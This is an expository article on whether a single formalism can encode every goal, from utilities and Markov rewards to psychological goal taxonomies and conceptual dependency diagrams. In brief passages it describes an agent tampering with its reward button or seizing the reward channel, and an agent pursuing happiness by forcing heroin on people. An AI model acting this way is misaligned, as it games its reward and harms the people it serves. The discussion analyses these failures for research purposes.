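# Representing arbitrary goals in one computational formalism: physical, mental, beneficial and malicious goals

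## What a goal is, and what representing one on a computer requires

A goal is what an agent's behaviour serves to bring about, maintain, avoid or do. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. For a computer to pursue a goal, someone has to put the goal into a definite form. Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and cognitive science have proposed many such forms, including numbers to maximise, logical formulas to make true and programs that score a course of events. Each of these is an encoding, or goal formalism, which consists of a formal language for writing goals and a rule that determines what each expression requires of the agent.

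It is unclear whether a single encoding could represent every goal. English can express "move the box to room B", "make Ann happy" and "ruin Ann's plans", but a notation that works well for the first might be useless for the other two. The first goal concerns an object's location. The second concerns Ann's state of mind, which nobody else can observe directly. The third depends on what Ann is planning, which the agent may first have to find out.

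Writers also disagree about how much the word "goal" covers. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal as a set of equally acceptable world states that an agent in a certain situation wants to achieve by its own action. A sunny day can't be a goal in this sense, because no action brings one about. Nor can "get more reward", because no particular amount would count as success. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal much more broadly, as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. For example, a rat may rank routes through a maze by how likely they are to lead to food when it is hungry, or to water when it is thirsty. An encoding for every goal would have to cover this broader definition, because many ordinary goals, such as avoiding Ann or earning as much as possible, have no state that counts as finishing.

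### The basic terms in one example

In one example, a household robot has two steps in which to act, and a box starts in room A. At each step the robot observes where the box is, then acts. It can push the box, which moves it through the doorway into room B with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. Or it can use its first step to fetch a trolley and its second to wheel the box into room B, which always succeeds.

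The house is the robot's environment, meaning whatever determines what the robot observes next. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation: "push until the box is through" is one policy, and "fetch the trolley, then wheel the box" is another. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions over a run. In the notation of Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an environment *e* gives the probability of each next observation *o*, and a policy π gives the probability of each next action *a*, so the two together fix how likely every history is:

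Pr(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = ∏ᵢ e(oᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) · π(aᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ)

Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a probability distribution over histories, and one can treat a goal as a preference among such distributions.

There are two common ways to express the preference in numbers. A utility function assigns one number to each whole outcome or history, such as 1 if the box is in room B at the end and 0 if it is not. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the expected total. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, uses rewards. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the box in room B, its two policies rank in the opposite order from their ranking under the utility function, although the two measures sound similar.

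| Policy | Expected utility | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push until the box is through | 0.96 | 1.76 |
| Fetch the trolley, then wheel the box | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pushing fails twice in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the box ends up in room B with probability 0.96. The trolley never fails, but the box stays in room A during the first step, so the robot earns only one point. Pushing earns an expected 0.8 points after the first step and 0.96 after the second. The utility function encodes the goal of having the box in room B at the end, while the reward encodes the goal of keeping it there for as much of the run as possible. Someone who says "get the box into room B" could mean either.

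According to Bowling and colleagues, a goal ranks histories, and the environment only limits which histories the agent can bring about. Widening the doorway, for example, might change the robot's best policy, but it would not change the robot's goal.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Treating what someone wants as a quantity is a strong assumption. The standard justification is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns an agent who chooses between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) and rests on four axioms. Bowling and colleagues explain the less obvious axioms using an apple, a banana and some chocolate as examples.

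- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Liking apples and bananas equally is fine, but having no view at all is not.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: an agent who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
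- Continuity: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, there is some weighting of an apple-or-chocolate coin at which the agent would just as soon have a banana for certain.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high under A. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so *u* and *a·u + b* describe the same preferences whenever *a* is positive.

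The numbers come from the break-even points that continuity guarantees. Suppose the robot's owner prefers "box delivered intact" to "box still in room A", and prefers that to "box smashed". The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of the middle outcome is the chance of safe delivery at which the owner finds a gamble between safe delivery and a smash exactly as good as leaving the box alone. If that chance is 90%, "box still in room A" gets a utility of 0.9, and the owner should want the robot to attempt the delivery only when the risk of a smash is below 10%.

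*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the theorem as the formal basis of the principle that one should maximise expected utility. The theorem places no limit on what the outcomes are about, so they can include Ann's happiness or the collapse of her plans. This generality alone does not prove that one encoding is enough.

That reading is hasty because the theorem covers only preferences that meet the axioms, and people have doubted the axioms. Bowling and colleagues mention early scepticism about independence and point to the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether values such as justice and mercy are comparable at all. If they are not, completeness fails. The theorem also assumes that the list of outcomes is already given. It does not provide a way to tell an outcome in which Ann is happy from one in which she is not.

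### The form of a goal and its meaning

The same goal can be written in more than one way. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe this using a distinction from linguistics. A goal's syntax is the expression itself and the rules for combining it with others, and its semantics is what the expression means. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in syntax but lead to roughly the same behaviour. The choice between them can still matter, because it is easier to start planning from one dish than from all the restaurants one might avoid.

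Abel and Ho treat rewards as syntax. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from how the reward function ranks policies, once the agent has some way of adding up rewards. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. A single utility also means nothing by itself, because the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary.

Small changes in how a goal is represented can accidentally change its meaning. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also tries to beat the previous day's time. If she rewards herself only for improvements, her best plan is to keep alternating between improving and slipping back. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that, to avoid this, the bonus must be the difference between the values of some "potential" before and after each step, so that the runner loses by slipping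 back what she gained by improving. The behaviour that was best for the original goal then remains best.

Goals can also be combined, which Abel and Ho illustrate with a rat. With goal A, the rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece. With goal B, it wants the big piece and a small pink piece. Each goal has its own best path. If the rat has both goals and averages the two paths, it might go straight to the big piece and miss the small ones. If it combines the goals before planning, it collects all three pieces. In symbols, π\*(A) ⊕ π\*(B) ≠ π\*(A ⊕ B), where π\* is the best policy for a goal and ⊕ stands for combining.

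The rat example rules out the simplest universal encoding, which would be to write down each goal as the policy that serves it. A complete list of what to do in every situation can record any behaviour, but merging the lists for two goals does not give the right list for the combined goal. A list also does not adapt when the world changes. Psychologists use this fact to tell goals from habits. They move the water in a maze that a rat has learned, and if the rat stops running to the old spot, they take that as evidence that it was after the water. Bowling and colleagues raise a related objection, that defining a goal by behaviour leaves an intelligent agent little to work out because the definition already contains the policy.

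### Three demands on a universal encoding

People who claim or deny that one encoding can represent every goal may have any of three demands in mind.

The weakest requirement is that the language has some expression for every goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact way to compare what languages can express. One language is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Mathematics alone can settle such questions, though the answers come with conditions. One condition, noted in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that anyone who writes goals as rewards has to leave out goals that involve incomparable values.

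A stronger requirement is that the statement refers to the intended thing. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of people who want an AI to put an apricot on a plate and who signal success with a reward button. They intend supplying a real apricot to be the only way to get the reward. But the goal they have defined, though precise, is about the agent's own input rather than the apricot, and a capable enough agent could get the same input by interfering with the button or taking over the reward channel.

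The choice of outcomes can itself cause the problem. If a history contains only what the robot observes and does, two situations can have identical histories even though Ann is happy in one and putting on a brave face in the other. No utility function on those histories can give the two situations different values. Bowling and colleagues allow for goals that belong to a designer, in which case the relevant history is the designer's stream of experience. This helps if the designer sees more than the robot does, but the difficulty remains because people care about things they never see. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. One of the worlds contains a genocide in an obscure country. The person would much prefer the world without it, but ranks the two about equally because the pictures do not show it.

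The third requirement is that an agent can act on the statement of the goal. Liron Shapira, in *Goal Completeness Is Like Turing Completeness for AGI*, calls an AI "goal-complete" if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future towards it. He compares this to a universal computer, which can run any program. A commenter objected that a machine acting at random forever would eventually reach any goal it was given, and Shapira agreed that such a machine is a degenerate case. Accepting arbitrary goals is therefore easy, and the hard part is steering towards them effectively.

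The same commenter also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no search method beats blind search on average across all possible objectives. If "every goal" includes every exact arrangement of the atoms in the universe, then on average a person doing their best achieves no more than the random machine. Others in the discussion replied that the goals that come up in our world are not a random draw from that set. The reply seems right, but it means that "every goal" cannot be taken literally under this demand, and a claim of universality has to come with a range of goals and a standard of success.

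An encoding that can state more goals may also be harder for an agent to act on. Encodings that allow any function from histories to numbers can state a very wide range of goals, but Subramani and colleagues describe them as generally intractable, meaning that agents cannot learn or plan for them with feasible data and computation. They suspect, but do not claim to have proved, that this holds for all the most expressive encodings in their comparison.

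People who disagree about universal encodings often have different requirements in mind. For example, a decision theorist, a critic and an engineer may all be right about the goal "make Ann happy" while seeming to disagree. The decision theorist can say that the goal is easy to encode, because a utility function can give a higher number to outcomes in which Ann is happier. The critic can answer that nobody knows how to connect that function to Ann's actual state of mind, and the engineer can add that no robot could plan with it.

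The main proposals are these:

- Write the goal as a quantity to maximise, either a utility or a sum of rewards; the claim that rewards suffice for all goals is known as the reward hypothesis.
- Write it as a formula or program about the course of events, for instance in temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "always".
- Write it as a statement about the agent's world model (its internal description of its surroundings, including what it does not observe directly), and have the agent judge plans by its current utility function instead of predicting the reward it will receive, a contrast that *Stable Pointers to Value II* draws.
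- Let the agent learn the goal from people, who often find it easier to judge an attempt than to write down what they want.
- Give up on a single language and pick from several according to the task, with Abel and Ho's table of goal languages as a partial inventory.

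## The range of goals an encoding would have to cover

Testing a claim that one encoding covers every goal requires a varied set of goals. Nobody has a complete list, but goals differ in a few regular ways: how they are structured in time, what they are about, how they would affect other people and what counts as success. These differences are largely independent. For example, "keep Ann asleep" and "keep the vase upright" both require maintaining a state, but one is about a mind and the other about an object.

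### How goals differ

The most familiar kind of goal is an achievement goal, such as moving a box to room B, which is complete once the box is there. A maintenance goal, such as keeping the room warm, is never complete in this way, and the agent can only keep meeting it or break it. An avoidance goal, such as never letting the cat out, requires that something not happen. Some goals are to perform an action, such as waving to Ann, and no later state of the world can substitute for the action. An agent may also want to find something out, which changes what it knows and can leave everything else unchanged.

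Hobbs and Gordon (2010), in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, wrote distinctions of this sort in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". Their subject is how people think they think, rather than how minds really work, and they found 27 everyday concepts for different types of goal. Their basic relation holds between an agent and a state or event that the agent has as a goal. Since knowing something is also a state, the same relation covers knowledge goals:

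knowledgeGoal(e, a) ⟺ ∃e₁ [goal(e₁, a) ∧ know′(e₁, a, e)]

Here e₁ is the state in which agent *a* knows *e*, and *a* has a knowledge goal about *e* exactly when *a* has e₁ as a goal. Replacing e₁ with the state "the box is in room B" gives an ordinary physical goal. Hobbs and Gordon report that they can also define goals to preserve a situation, goals with deadlines, and competitive and adversarial goals, though they do not print those definitions. Programmers of software agents draw similar distinctions, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues have proposed a single definition to cover them.

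A goal can be about material things, the agent's own mind, someone else's mind or something abstract. Abstract goals are odd because the thing wanted has no location. A mathematician who wants a proof can produce a physical result by writing one down, or a mental result by coming to understand it, but she cannot make a theorem provable.

A goal is beneficial if the aim is for someone else to be better off, and malicious if the aim is for someone else to be worse off or to fail. Most goals are neither. Economists often represent concern or ill will toward others by letting one person's utility depend on another's, which they call interdependent utilities.

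Goals also differ in what counts as success. A goal of moving a box to room B is either met or not, whereas with savings more is always better, and someone who needs a ladder may be content with any ladder that reaches. Success can also depend on how rivals perform. A runner who finishes in four hours may come first or last, so an encoding of "win the race" has to include the other runners' times among the outcomes.

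Goals also differ in how hard they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents partly by the complexity of the goals they can pursue, noting that turning off a light switch is easier than finding a life partner or choosing an interest rate for a national economy. A hard goal can be short to state, such as "win this game of chess", but two of the paper's sources of complexity do affect a goal's form. A goal may have several criteria that the agent has to balance, as when a search drone should cover a lot of ground while saving energy and avoiding hazards. It may also come with a constraint, such as "achieve X without letting Y happen". For example, "deliver the parcel without waking Ann" joins an achievement goal about an object to an avoidance goal about a mind, so an encoding must be able to combine goals of different kinds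 as well as state each one.

### Seven test goals

Seven goals for the household robot can serve as a test:

1. The box ends up in room B.
2. The room stays between 18 and 22 °C.
3. The robot finds out whether the door is locked.
4. Ann comes to know that the door is locked.
5. Ann is happy.
6. Ann fails at whatever she is trying to do.
7. The parcel arrives with probability at least 95%, and a higher probability is no better.

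| Goal | Shape in time | Subject | Attitude to others | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Box | Achieve | Matter | Indifferent | Pass or fail |
| 2. Temperature | Maintain | Matter | Indifferent | Good enough |
| 3. Door, robot | Find out | Robot's own mind | Indifferent | Pass or fail |
| 4. Door, Ann | Achieve | Ann's mind | Indifferent as worded | Pass or fail |
| 5. Ann happy | Achieve or maintain | Ann's mind | Beneficial | Unstated |
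| 6. Ann fails | Avoid (her success) | Ann's aims and whatever they concern | Malicious | Pass or fail |
| 7. Parcel | Achieve | Matter | Indifferent | Good enough |

Seven goals are too few to cover every combination. None of them involves an abstract object, a rival or an action done for its own sake, so an encoding that works for all seven might still work poorly for "prove the theorem", "clean faster than the neighbour's robot" or "wave to Ann".

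Goal 1 requires little more than a way to refer to the box, the room and the end of the run. The robot also needs some way to tell whether it has succeeded, and for a box, a camera is enough. Rolf and Asada argue that a goal always comes with a way to detect what the agent's own action has brought about, so that the agent can compare the result with the goal.

Goal 2 depends on the room's whole temperature history, since a room at 20 °C in the evening may have been at 30 °C at noon. Whoever encodes the goal also has to decide whether one minute at 23 °C means the goal failed for the entire day or only for that minute.

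The encoding of goal 3 has to refer to the state of the door when the robot received the goal. If the goal were written only as "the robot knows that the door is locked, or knows that it is unlocked", the robot could meet it by locking the door. It would then know that the door is locked without learning whether it had been locked before.

Goal 4 involves a second mind. Knowledge requires truth, so if the robot tells Ann that an open door is locked, it gives her only a false belief. The robot has to keep track of both the door and what Ann thinks about it. If the door is open, the robot could lock it and then tell her, which may or may not be what the person who set the goal intended.

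Goal 5 is the shortest of the seven and perhaps the least clear. It does not specify how happy Ann should be, or for how long. Herd, Read and colleagues observe in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that we have no physical description of human happiness and arguably do not know exactly what we mean by the word. An agent that starts out making people happy in conventional ways might learn more and conclude that forcing heroin on them works better. Herd and colleagues consider it impossible, or at best impractically slow, to specify such a goal fully by hand. They are writing about agents that keep learning after someone has fixed their goals, and they suggest that a system closer to human motivation might do better.

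Goal 6 refers to another goal without naming it. If Ann is baking, the robot should ruin the cake, and if she is looking for her keys, it should keep them hidden. In Hobbs and Gordon's definitions, a person fails if she tries to bring something about and it does not happen, and succeeds only if her trying causes it to happen. If all Ann wants is dinner on the table, and her cooking comes to nothing but her brother arrives with a takeaway, she has neither succeeded nor failed. To make her fail, the robot would have to stop dinner from arriving by any route. It could not simply talk her out of cooking, because she has to try in order to fail.

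Goal 7 is about a probability, and observing a single delivery isn't enough to tell whether its probability of arrival was 95% or 60%. Assigning a utility of 1 to arrival and 0 to non-arrival doesn't capture the goal either. Expected utility then equals the probability of arrival, so the robot would prefer 99% to 95%, although the two are equally good under the goal.

### What people want, according to psychologists

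Psychologists' catalogues of human goals offer some check on whether the test goals are representative. Ford and Nichols distinguished 24 types, and Ford (2026), in *APG Personal Application Guide*, gives the current list. Each type is worded both as something to attain and as something to avoid. "Understanding", for example, covers gaining knowledge and avoiding confusion.

Eight of the 24 types concern relations with other people, including belonging, fairness, giving support and superiority over others. About ten more concern the person's own feelings or understanding. Ford describes even physical well-being as feeling healthy and energetic, so it is partly a goal about one's own mind. No type is a goal of harming someone. Superiority comes closest, but a person can achieve it just by doing well.

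Stover and Benight (2023), in *Development of the Personal Goal Identification Scale*, describe the theory behind the list as providing a taxonomy of "all possible human goals". They developed a measure of these goals in an online study, and a statistical model with 24 factors fitted the answers acceptably after revision. This is some evidence that the 24 types are distinct, but it cannot show that the list is complete, because the questionnaire was built from those types and could not reveal others.

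Chulef, Read and Walsh (2001) began with a longer list, of 135 goals, and asked ordinary people to sort cards naming them into piles of goals that went together. The researchers then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups items by similarity, to turn the piles into a hierarchy. Read and Walsh later worked with new colleagues on *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017), which criticises the earlier study for its narrow sample, for clusters with only two members and for a list that contained almost nothing people try to avoid.

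In the new study, 489 participants, all living in the United States and aged 18 to 70, sorted 161 motives into groups on a computer. This took about 45 minutes, whereas rating the similarity of every pair would have taken each person 12,880 judgements and about 11 hours. Talevich and colleagues measured the similarity of two motives by how many people put them in the same group. They then used Ward's method, which merges clusters step by step while keeping the variation inside each one as small as possible. Three of the researchers debated where to divide the clusters and settled on 44 specific ones, which join into nine broad clusters and then into three.

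| Broadest level | The nine broad clusters |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Morality and virtue; religion and spirituality; self-actualisation |
| Communion | Avoidance; social relating; health; family |
| Agency | Mastery and competence; financial and occupational success |

Judging by their members, 17 of the 44 specific clusters concern other people or relationships with them, from friendship, emotional intimacy and family life to avoiding rejection and controlling others. Another six are mainly about the person's own feelings or outlook, such as happiness, self-knowledge and avoiding stress. That makes 23, just over half, and a broader count would add clusters about learning and reasoning. Only about four are mainly about bodies or possessions. Talevich and colleagues do not divide the clusters this way, and a few could go on either side, but goals about minds and relationships are clearly common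 enough that an encoding would have to cover them from the start.

However, these proportions do not carry over to goals in general. Talevich and colleagues collected motives, meaning things that people want and that drive their behaviour. They left out goals that are only steps towards something else, such as walking across a room or picking up a glass. A household robot would spend most of its time on steps like these, and most of them are physical.

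Getting revenge is the only one of the 161 motives that plainly consists in harming someone. It is in a cluster with controlling others, making decisions for them and getting what one wants from them. That cluster belongs to Communion, while helping others belongs to Meaning, so the participants did not treat revenge and help as closely related. But they were judging similarity of theme, and two goals with different themes can still have the same logical form.

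Psychologists do not agree on how many motives there are, and Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021) note in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* that there is no consensus on which ones to include. They derived 15 from evolutionary theory and confirmed 14 of them in a survey of 500 people in the UK. It would therefore be unwise to give an encoding a separate slot for each motive on any one list. A small set of parts that people can combine into new goals would depend less on which list is right.

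### Positive goals and harmful side effects

A "positive goal" can mean a goal that benefits someone, or a goal to bring something about rather than avoid it. Psychologists call the second distinction approach versus avoidance. All four combinations occur. Making Ann happy is a beneficial approach goal, and keeping her from getting hurt is a beneficial avoidance goal. A spiteful colleague might have the harmful approach goal of getting Ann fired, or the harmful avoidance goal of preventing her from ever being promoted. Being able to put "not" in front of a goal lets a notation distinguish approach from avoidance, but not benefit from harm. From here on, "positive" means beneficial.

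An agent can also cause harm without malice. Suppose the robot vacuums at night and the noise keeps Ann awake, so that she fails her driving test the next day. The vacuuming helped cause the failure, but that does not make the failure the robot's goal. Hobbs and Gordon distinguish causing something from trying to bring it about. An agent tries to bring something about when it takes an action *because* the action is a subgoal, a step that it believes will help. In their example, Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a grocery store, not knowing that Chris is shopping there. The drive may lead to a meeting, but Pat was not trying to meet Chris by driving there.

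A malicious robot might vacuum in exactly the same way, so one night's behaviour may not be enough to tell the two apart. It is more informative to know what each would do if Ann slept through the noise, because the robot that only wants a clean floor would carry on, while the malicious one would look for another way to wake her.

Harm used as a means falls between harm as a side effect and harm as a final goal. If the robot locks Ann in her bedroom so that she can't interrupt a delivery, then confining her is a subgoal, and in Hobbs and Gordon's theory every subgoal is also a goal. But the robot's final goal concerns only the parcel, and it would not try to confine Ann if she were out. To classify this case correctly, an encoding has to record which goals the agent has for their own sake and which it has only as means to other goals. The distinction also affects the remedy. A constraint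 such as "without disturbing Ann" can rule out both the noise and the locked door, but if the goal is for Ann to fail, adding a constraint would either leave the malice in place or contradict the goal.

### A jet engine and companionship in one notation

In *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance*, Ho (2022) attempts to describe physical and social purposes in a single notation. A thing's function is what it is for, and its affordances are what it makes possible, such as standing on a sturdy box. Ho treats the two terms as nearly interchangeable and holds that describing a function always involves specifying a goal.

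The notation builds on conceptual dependency, AI researcher Roger Schank's system for representing the meaning of sentences. Its diagrams link an actor to an action and an object, and use arrows to show what causes what. Ho adds "elaborations", which break an action such as kicking into smaller steps, and "structure anchors", which attach a picture-like model to a word, such as a jointed three-dimensional figure to "person". This breakdown stops at ground-level concepts such as location, time and basic emotions. In Ho's view, a system must have these built in because it cannot learn them or define them in terms of other concepts.

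For a jet engine, the diagram starts with air entering the compressor, which squeezes it to a higher pressure and moves it into the combustion chamber. There, burning fuel heats the air and makes it expand. The hot air turns the turbine, which drives the compressor through a shaft. The air then leaves the back of the engine with great force, pushing the engine forward. By following the arrows, a system with this diagram could work out that if something blocked the air after the compressor, no air would come out at the back.

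Ho describes the search for companionship as the same kind of sequence. A lonely person finds a suitable place on social media, composes a message and posts it, and each step is a goal that serves the next. But a good message only makes companionship more likely, whereas the engine's thrust reliably moves the aircraft. People also want companionship for its own sake, while flying is a means to something else, perhaps visiting friends.

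Schank's older diagrams, which Ho adopts, go further in covering mental and hostile goals. In the diagram for a threat, a speaker communicates something that causes another person to believe the speaker will hurt them if they do a certain thing. The diagram connects the belief, the condition and the harm with the same causal arrows as the engine. Ho adds that the victim can use the diagram to plan, since breaking any link in the chain prevents the harm.

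The threat diagram is good evidence that one notation can state goals about matter, minds and harm. Ho also argues more generally that conceptual dependency can represent most or all of natural language, that language can describe any function, and that the notation can therefore represent most or all functions. This argument is weaker. Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion concerns only what the notation can express, not whether an agent could recognise or bring about what it describes. Most of the detailed examples are physical, including chairs, a piercing tool and the engine, and Ho leaves encoding the 161 motives to future work.

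The ground-level concepts also help less in describing Ann than in describing the robot. In Ho's scheme, "pleased" is one of the built-in emotions and gets its meaning from an internal state of the system that uses the word. A robot with such a state could apply the word to itself, but for goal 5 it would have to apply it to Ann, whose internal states it does not share.

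## Goals as quantities to maximise

Ho's diagrams describe a goal through the causes and effects that make it up. A more common approach in AI is to measure how well things are going with a number that the agent tries to maximise. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected total reward. The idea is so widespread that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* counts it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

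### The case for one number

A simple reward can produce complicated behaviour. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go. Earlier researchers had written separate objectives for openings, tactics, endgames and the shapes that stones form on the board. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last step of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward alone, it found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. Its designers did not have to weigh openings against endgames, because each mattered only as far as it helped to win.

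Silver and colleagues propose that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from pursuing a single reward, a claim that Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) dispute in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Silver and colleagues keep this proposal separate from Sutton's. AlphaZero is evidence that pursuing one reward can produce many abilities, but it doesn't show that every goal has a matching reward, which a universal encoding requires.

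Silver and colleagues note that rewards can represent a variety of goals. A reward can combine several objectives with different weights, or favour early results over late ones. It can also come from a person who gives a thumbs up or fills in a survey, which allows for vague goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. For example, a person could reward a robot whenever they felt happy, although the robot might then learn to get the reward without making them happy.

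The best argument for using a single number is that it settles every trade-off. Bowling and colleagues imagine a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Three separate goals don't determine whether the taxi should take a shortcut that is faster but riskier. Suppose the taxi loses 1 point per minute, half a point per kilowatt-hour and 10 million points for a serious crash. A shortcut that saves five minutes and uses two extra kilowatt-hours gains 4 points, so the taxi should take it only if it adds less than a 1 in 2.5 million chance of a crash.

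Anyone who lets taxis drive accepts some risk of a crash in exchange for convenience. This trade-off exists whether or not anyone puts a number on how bad a crash is, but without a number it is harder to check whether the taxi makes the trade-off consistently. Many people dislike choosing such numbers, and they are hard to set even for minor harms, such as a household robot scuffing a wall.

### Two of the test goals as rewards

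Goal 1 is for the box to end up in room B. Rewarding the robot for every step that the box spends there ranks the policies wrongly, as in the earlier two-step example. A better reward is +1 when the box enters room B and −1 when it leaves. These rewards cancel out if the box goes in and comes back out, so the total at any moment is 1 if the box is in room B and 0 if it is not. Pushing then gives an expected total of 0.96 and the trolley gives 1, the same as under the utility function.

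Many reinforcement learning systems also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step it is delayed. This can change the goal from "get the box into room B" to "get the box into room B, preferably soon". With γ = 0.9, pushing earns 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.944 and the trolley earns 0.9, so the robot would push.

Goal 2 is for the room to stay between 18 and 22 °C. On a lenient reading, every minute outside the range is equally bad, and the designer can encode this as a reward of −1 for each such minute. On a strict reading, a single minute outside the range means the goal fails for the whole day. The designer can encode this by giving −1 for a minute outside the range and setting the discount factor for that minute to 0, so that later rewards don't count. The total is then −1 if the temperature ever left the range and 0 if it did not.

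| Heating plan | Expected minutes out of range | Chance of leaving the range |
|---|---|---|
| The room is too cold for one minute every morning | 1 | 100% |
| The room is perfect, except for a 10% chance that the boiler fails for three hours | 18 | 10% |

The lenient reward favours the first plan and the strict reward favours the second. Oddly, the strict reward also gives the robot no reason to warm the room up again once it has been too cold for a minute.

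An owner might therefore want something in between, such as a penalty of 100 for leaving the range at all plus 1 for every minute outside it. This is harder to encode because the robot can't tell from the current temperature whether it has already incurred the penalty of 100, so the reward would have to depend on what happened earlier.

### When rewards are enough

A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which goals such a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the agent always likes the first policy's histories at least as much as the second's.

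If these preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function *u* on histories, and turning it into a reward is trivial. After a history *h*, the reward for a further step *t* is the amount by which that step changes the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, just as the payments for the box did. But computing them may require a complete memory of the past, which an agent or observer with limited memory does not have. To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Here *t* is any single step (an observation and an action), *A* and *B* are any two lotteries over histories, *t·A* is the step *t* followed by *A*, and ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. The weight *q* stands for 1/(1 + γ(t)), where γ(t) is a discount factor that may differ from step to step:

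q(t·A) + (1 − q)B ∼ q(t·B) + (1 − q)A

The axiom is easier to understand in terms of utilities. Since (1 − q)/q equals γ(t), dividing through by *q* and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step before two futures can weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends only on that step. Suppose the robot's owner prefers future A to future B, and the robot must first spend a step recharging. If recharging reduces the owner's preference for A over B to 90% of its strength, it must do the same to the preference between any other two futures. The preference disappears if γ is 0, but it can never reverse.

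Now let *B* be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step *t* alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

This is the standard formula of reinforcement learning, in which the value of a run is the reward now plus the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward *r* and discount γ represent them in this way. The reward is unique except for its scale. The preferences also determine the discount, so whether to discount is not a separate choice.

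The heating owner who wants something in between violates the fifth axiom. At the start of the day, the owner would lose 101 points from the one-minute chill and an expected 28 from the risky boiler (a 10% chance of losing 280), so the owner prefers the boiler. After a minute outside the range, the owner has already lost the 100-point penalty. The chill would now lose 1 more point and the boiler an expected 18, so the owner prefers the chill.

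Bowling and colleagues' result turns a vague dispute about rewards into one about whether reasonable goals meet the five axioms. They say it neither confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. Psychologists have found that people's choices violate the first four axioms in many ways, but Bowling and colleagues reply that people can pursue a consistent goal badly.

Goal 7, a harder case, requires the parcel to arrive with probability at least 95%, and a higher probability is no better. Suppose half of all days are dry and half are icy. The robot always delivers on dry days. On icy days it can take a careful route that succeeds 95% of the time or a quick route that succeeds 90% of the time. If the robot plans before it knows the weather, it can choose the quick route for icy days, because its overall chance of success is (100% + 90%)/2 = 95%. But if it already knows the day is icy and considers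 only that day, the same goal rules out the quick route, because 90% is below the threshold.

This pattern violates independence, since mixing both routes with the same dry days removes the preference between them. It also violates a weaker condition that Bowling and colleagues call sequential consistency, under which the best way to continue from a given point does not depend on what might have happened instead. They think this condition is much harder to reject than independence. That seems right for a single delivery, but a courier company that has promised customers a 95% success rate over the year cares about the average over all days, including those that turned out differently. If that promise counts as a goal, no utility function over the histories of single days can express it.

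The theorem covers two kinds of goal, which Bowling and colleagues call subjective and objective. A goal is subjective if the agent can work out the reward from its own observations. Objective goals belong to a designer who sends the agent its rewards. For example, an owner with a thermometer might reward a robot that lacks one for keeping the room warm. In this case the five axioms apply to the designer's preferences, which makes the fifth axiom less restrictive than it looks, because the designer's latest observation can include notes about the past.

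### A goal that no Markov reward can express

Before this theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. In their thought experiment, Alice must convey a task to Bob, a learning agent, using only rewards. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each type, they found tasks that Alice cannot convey.

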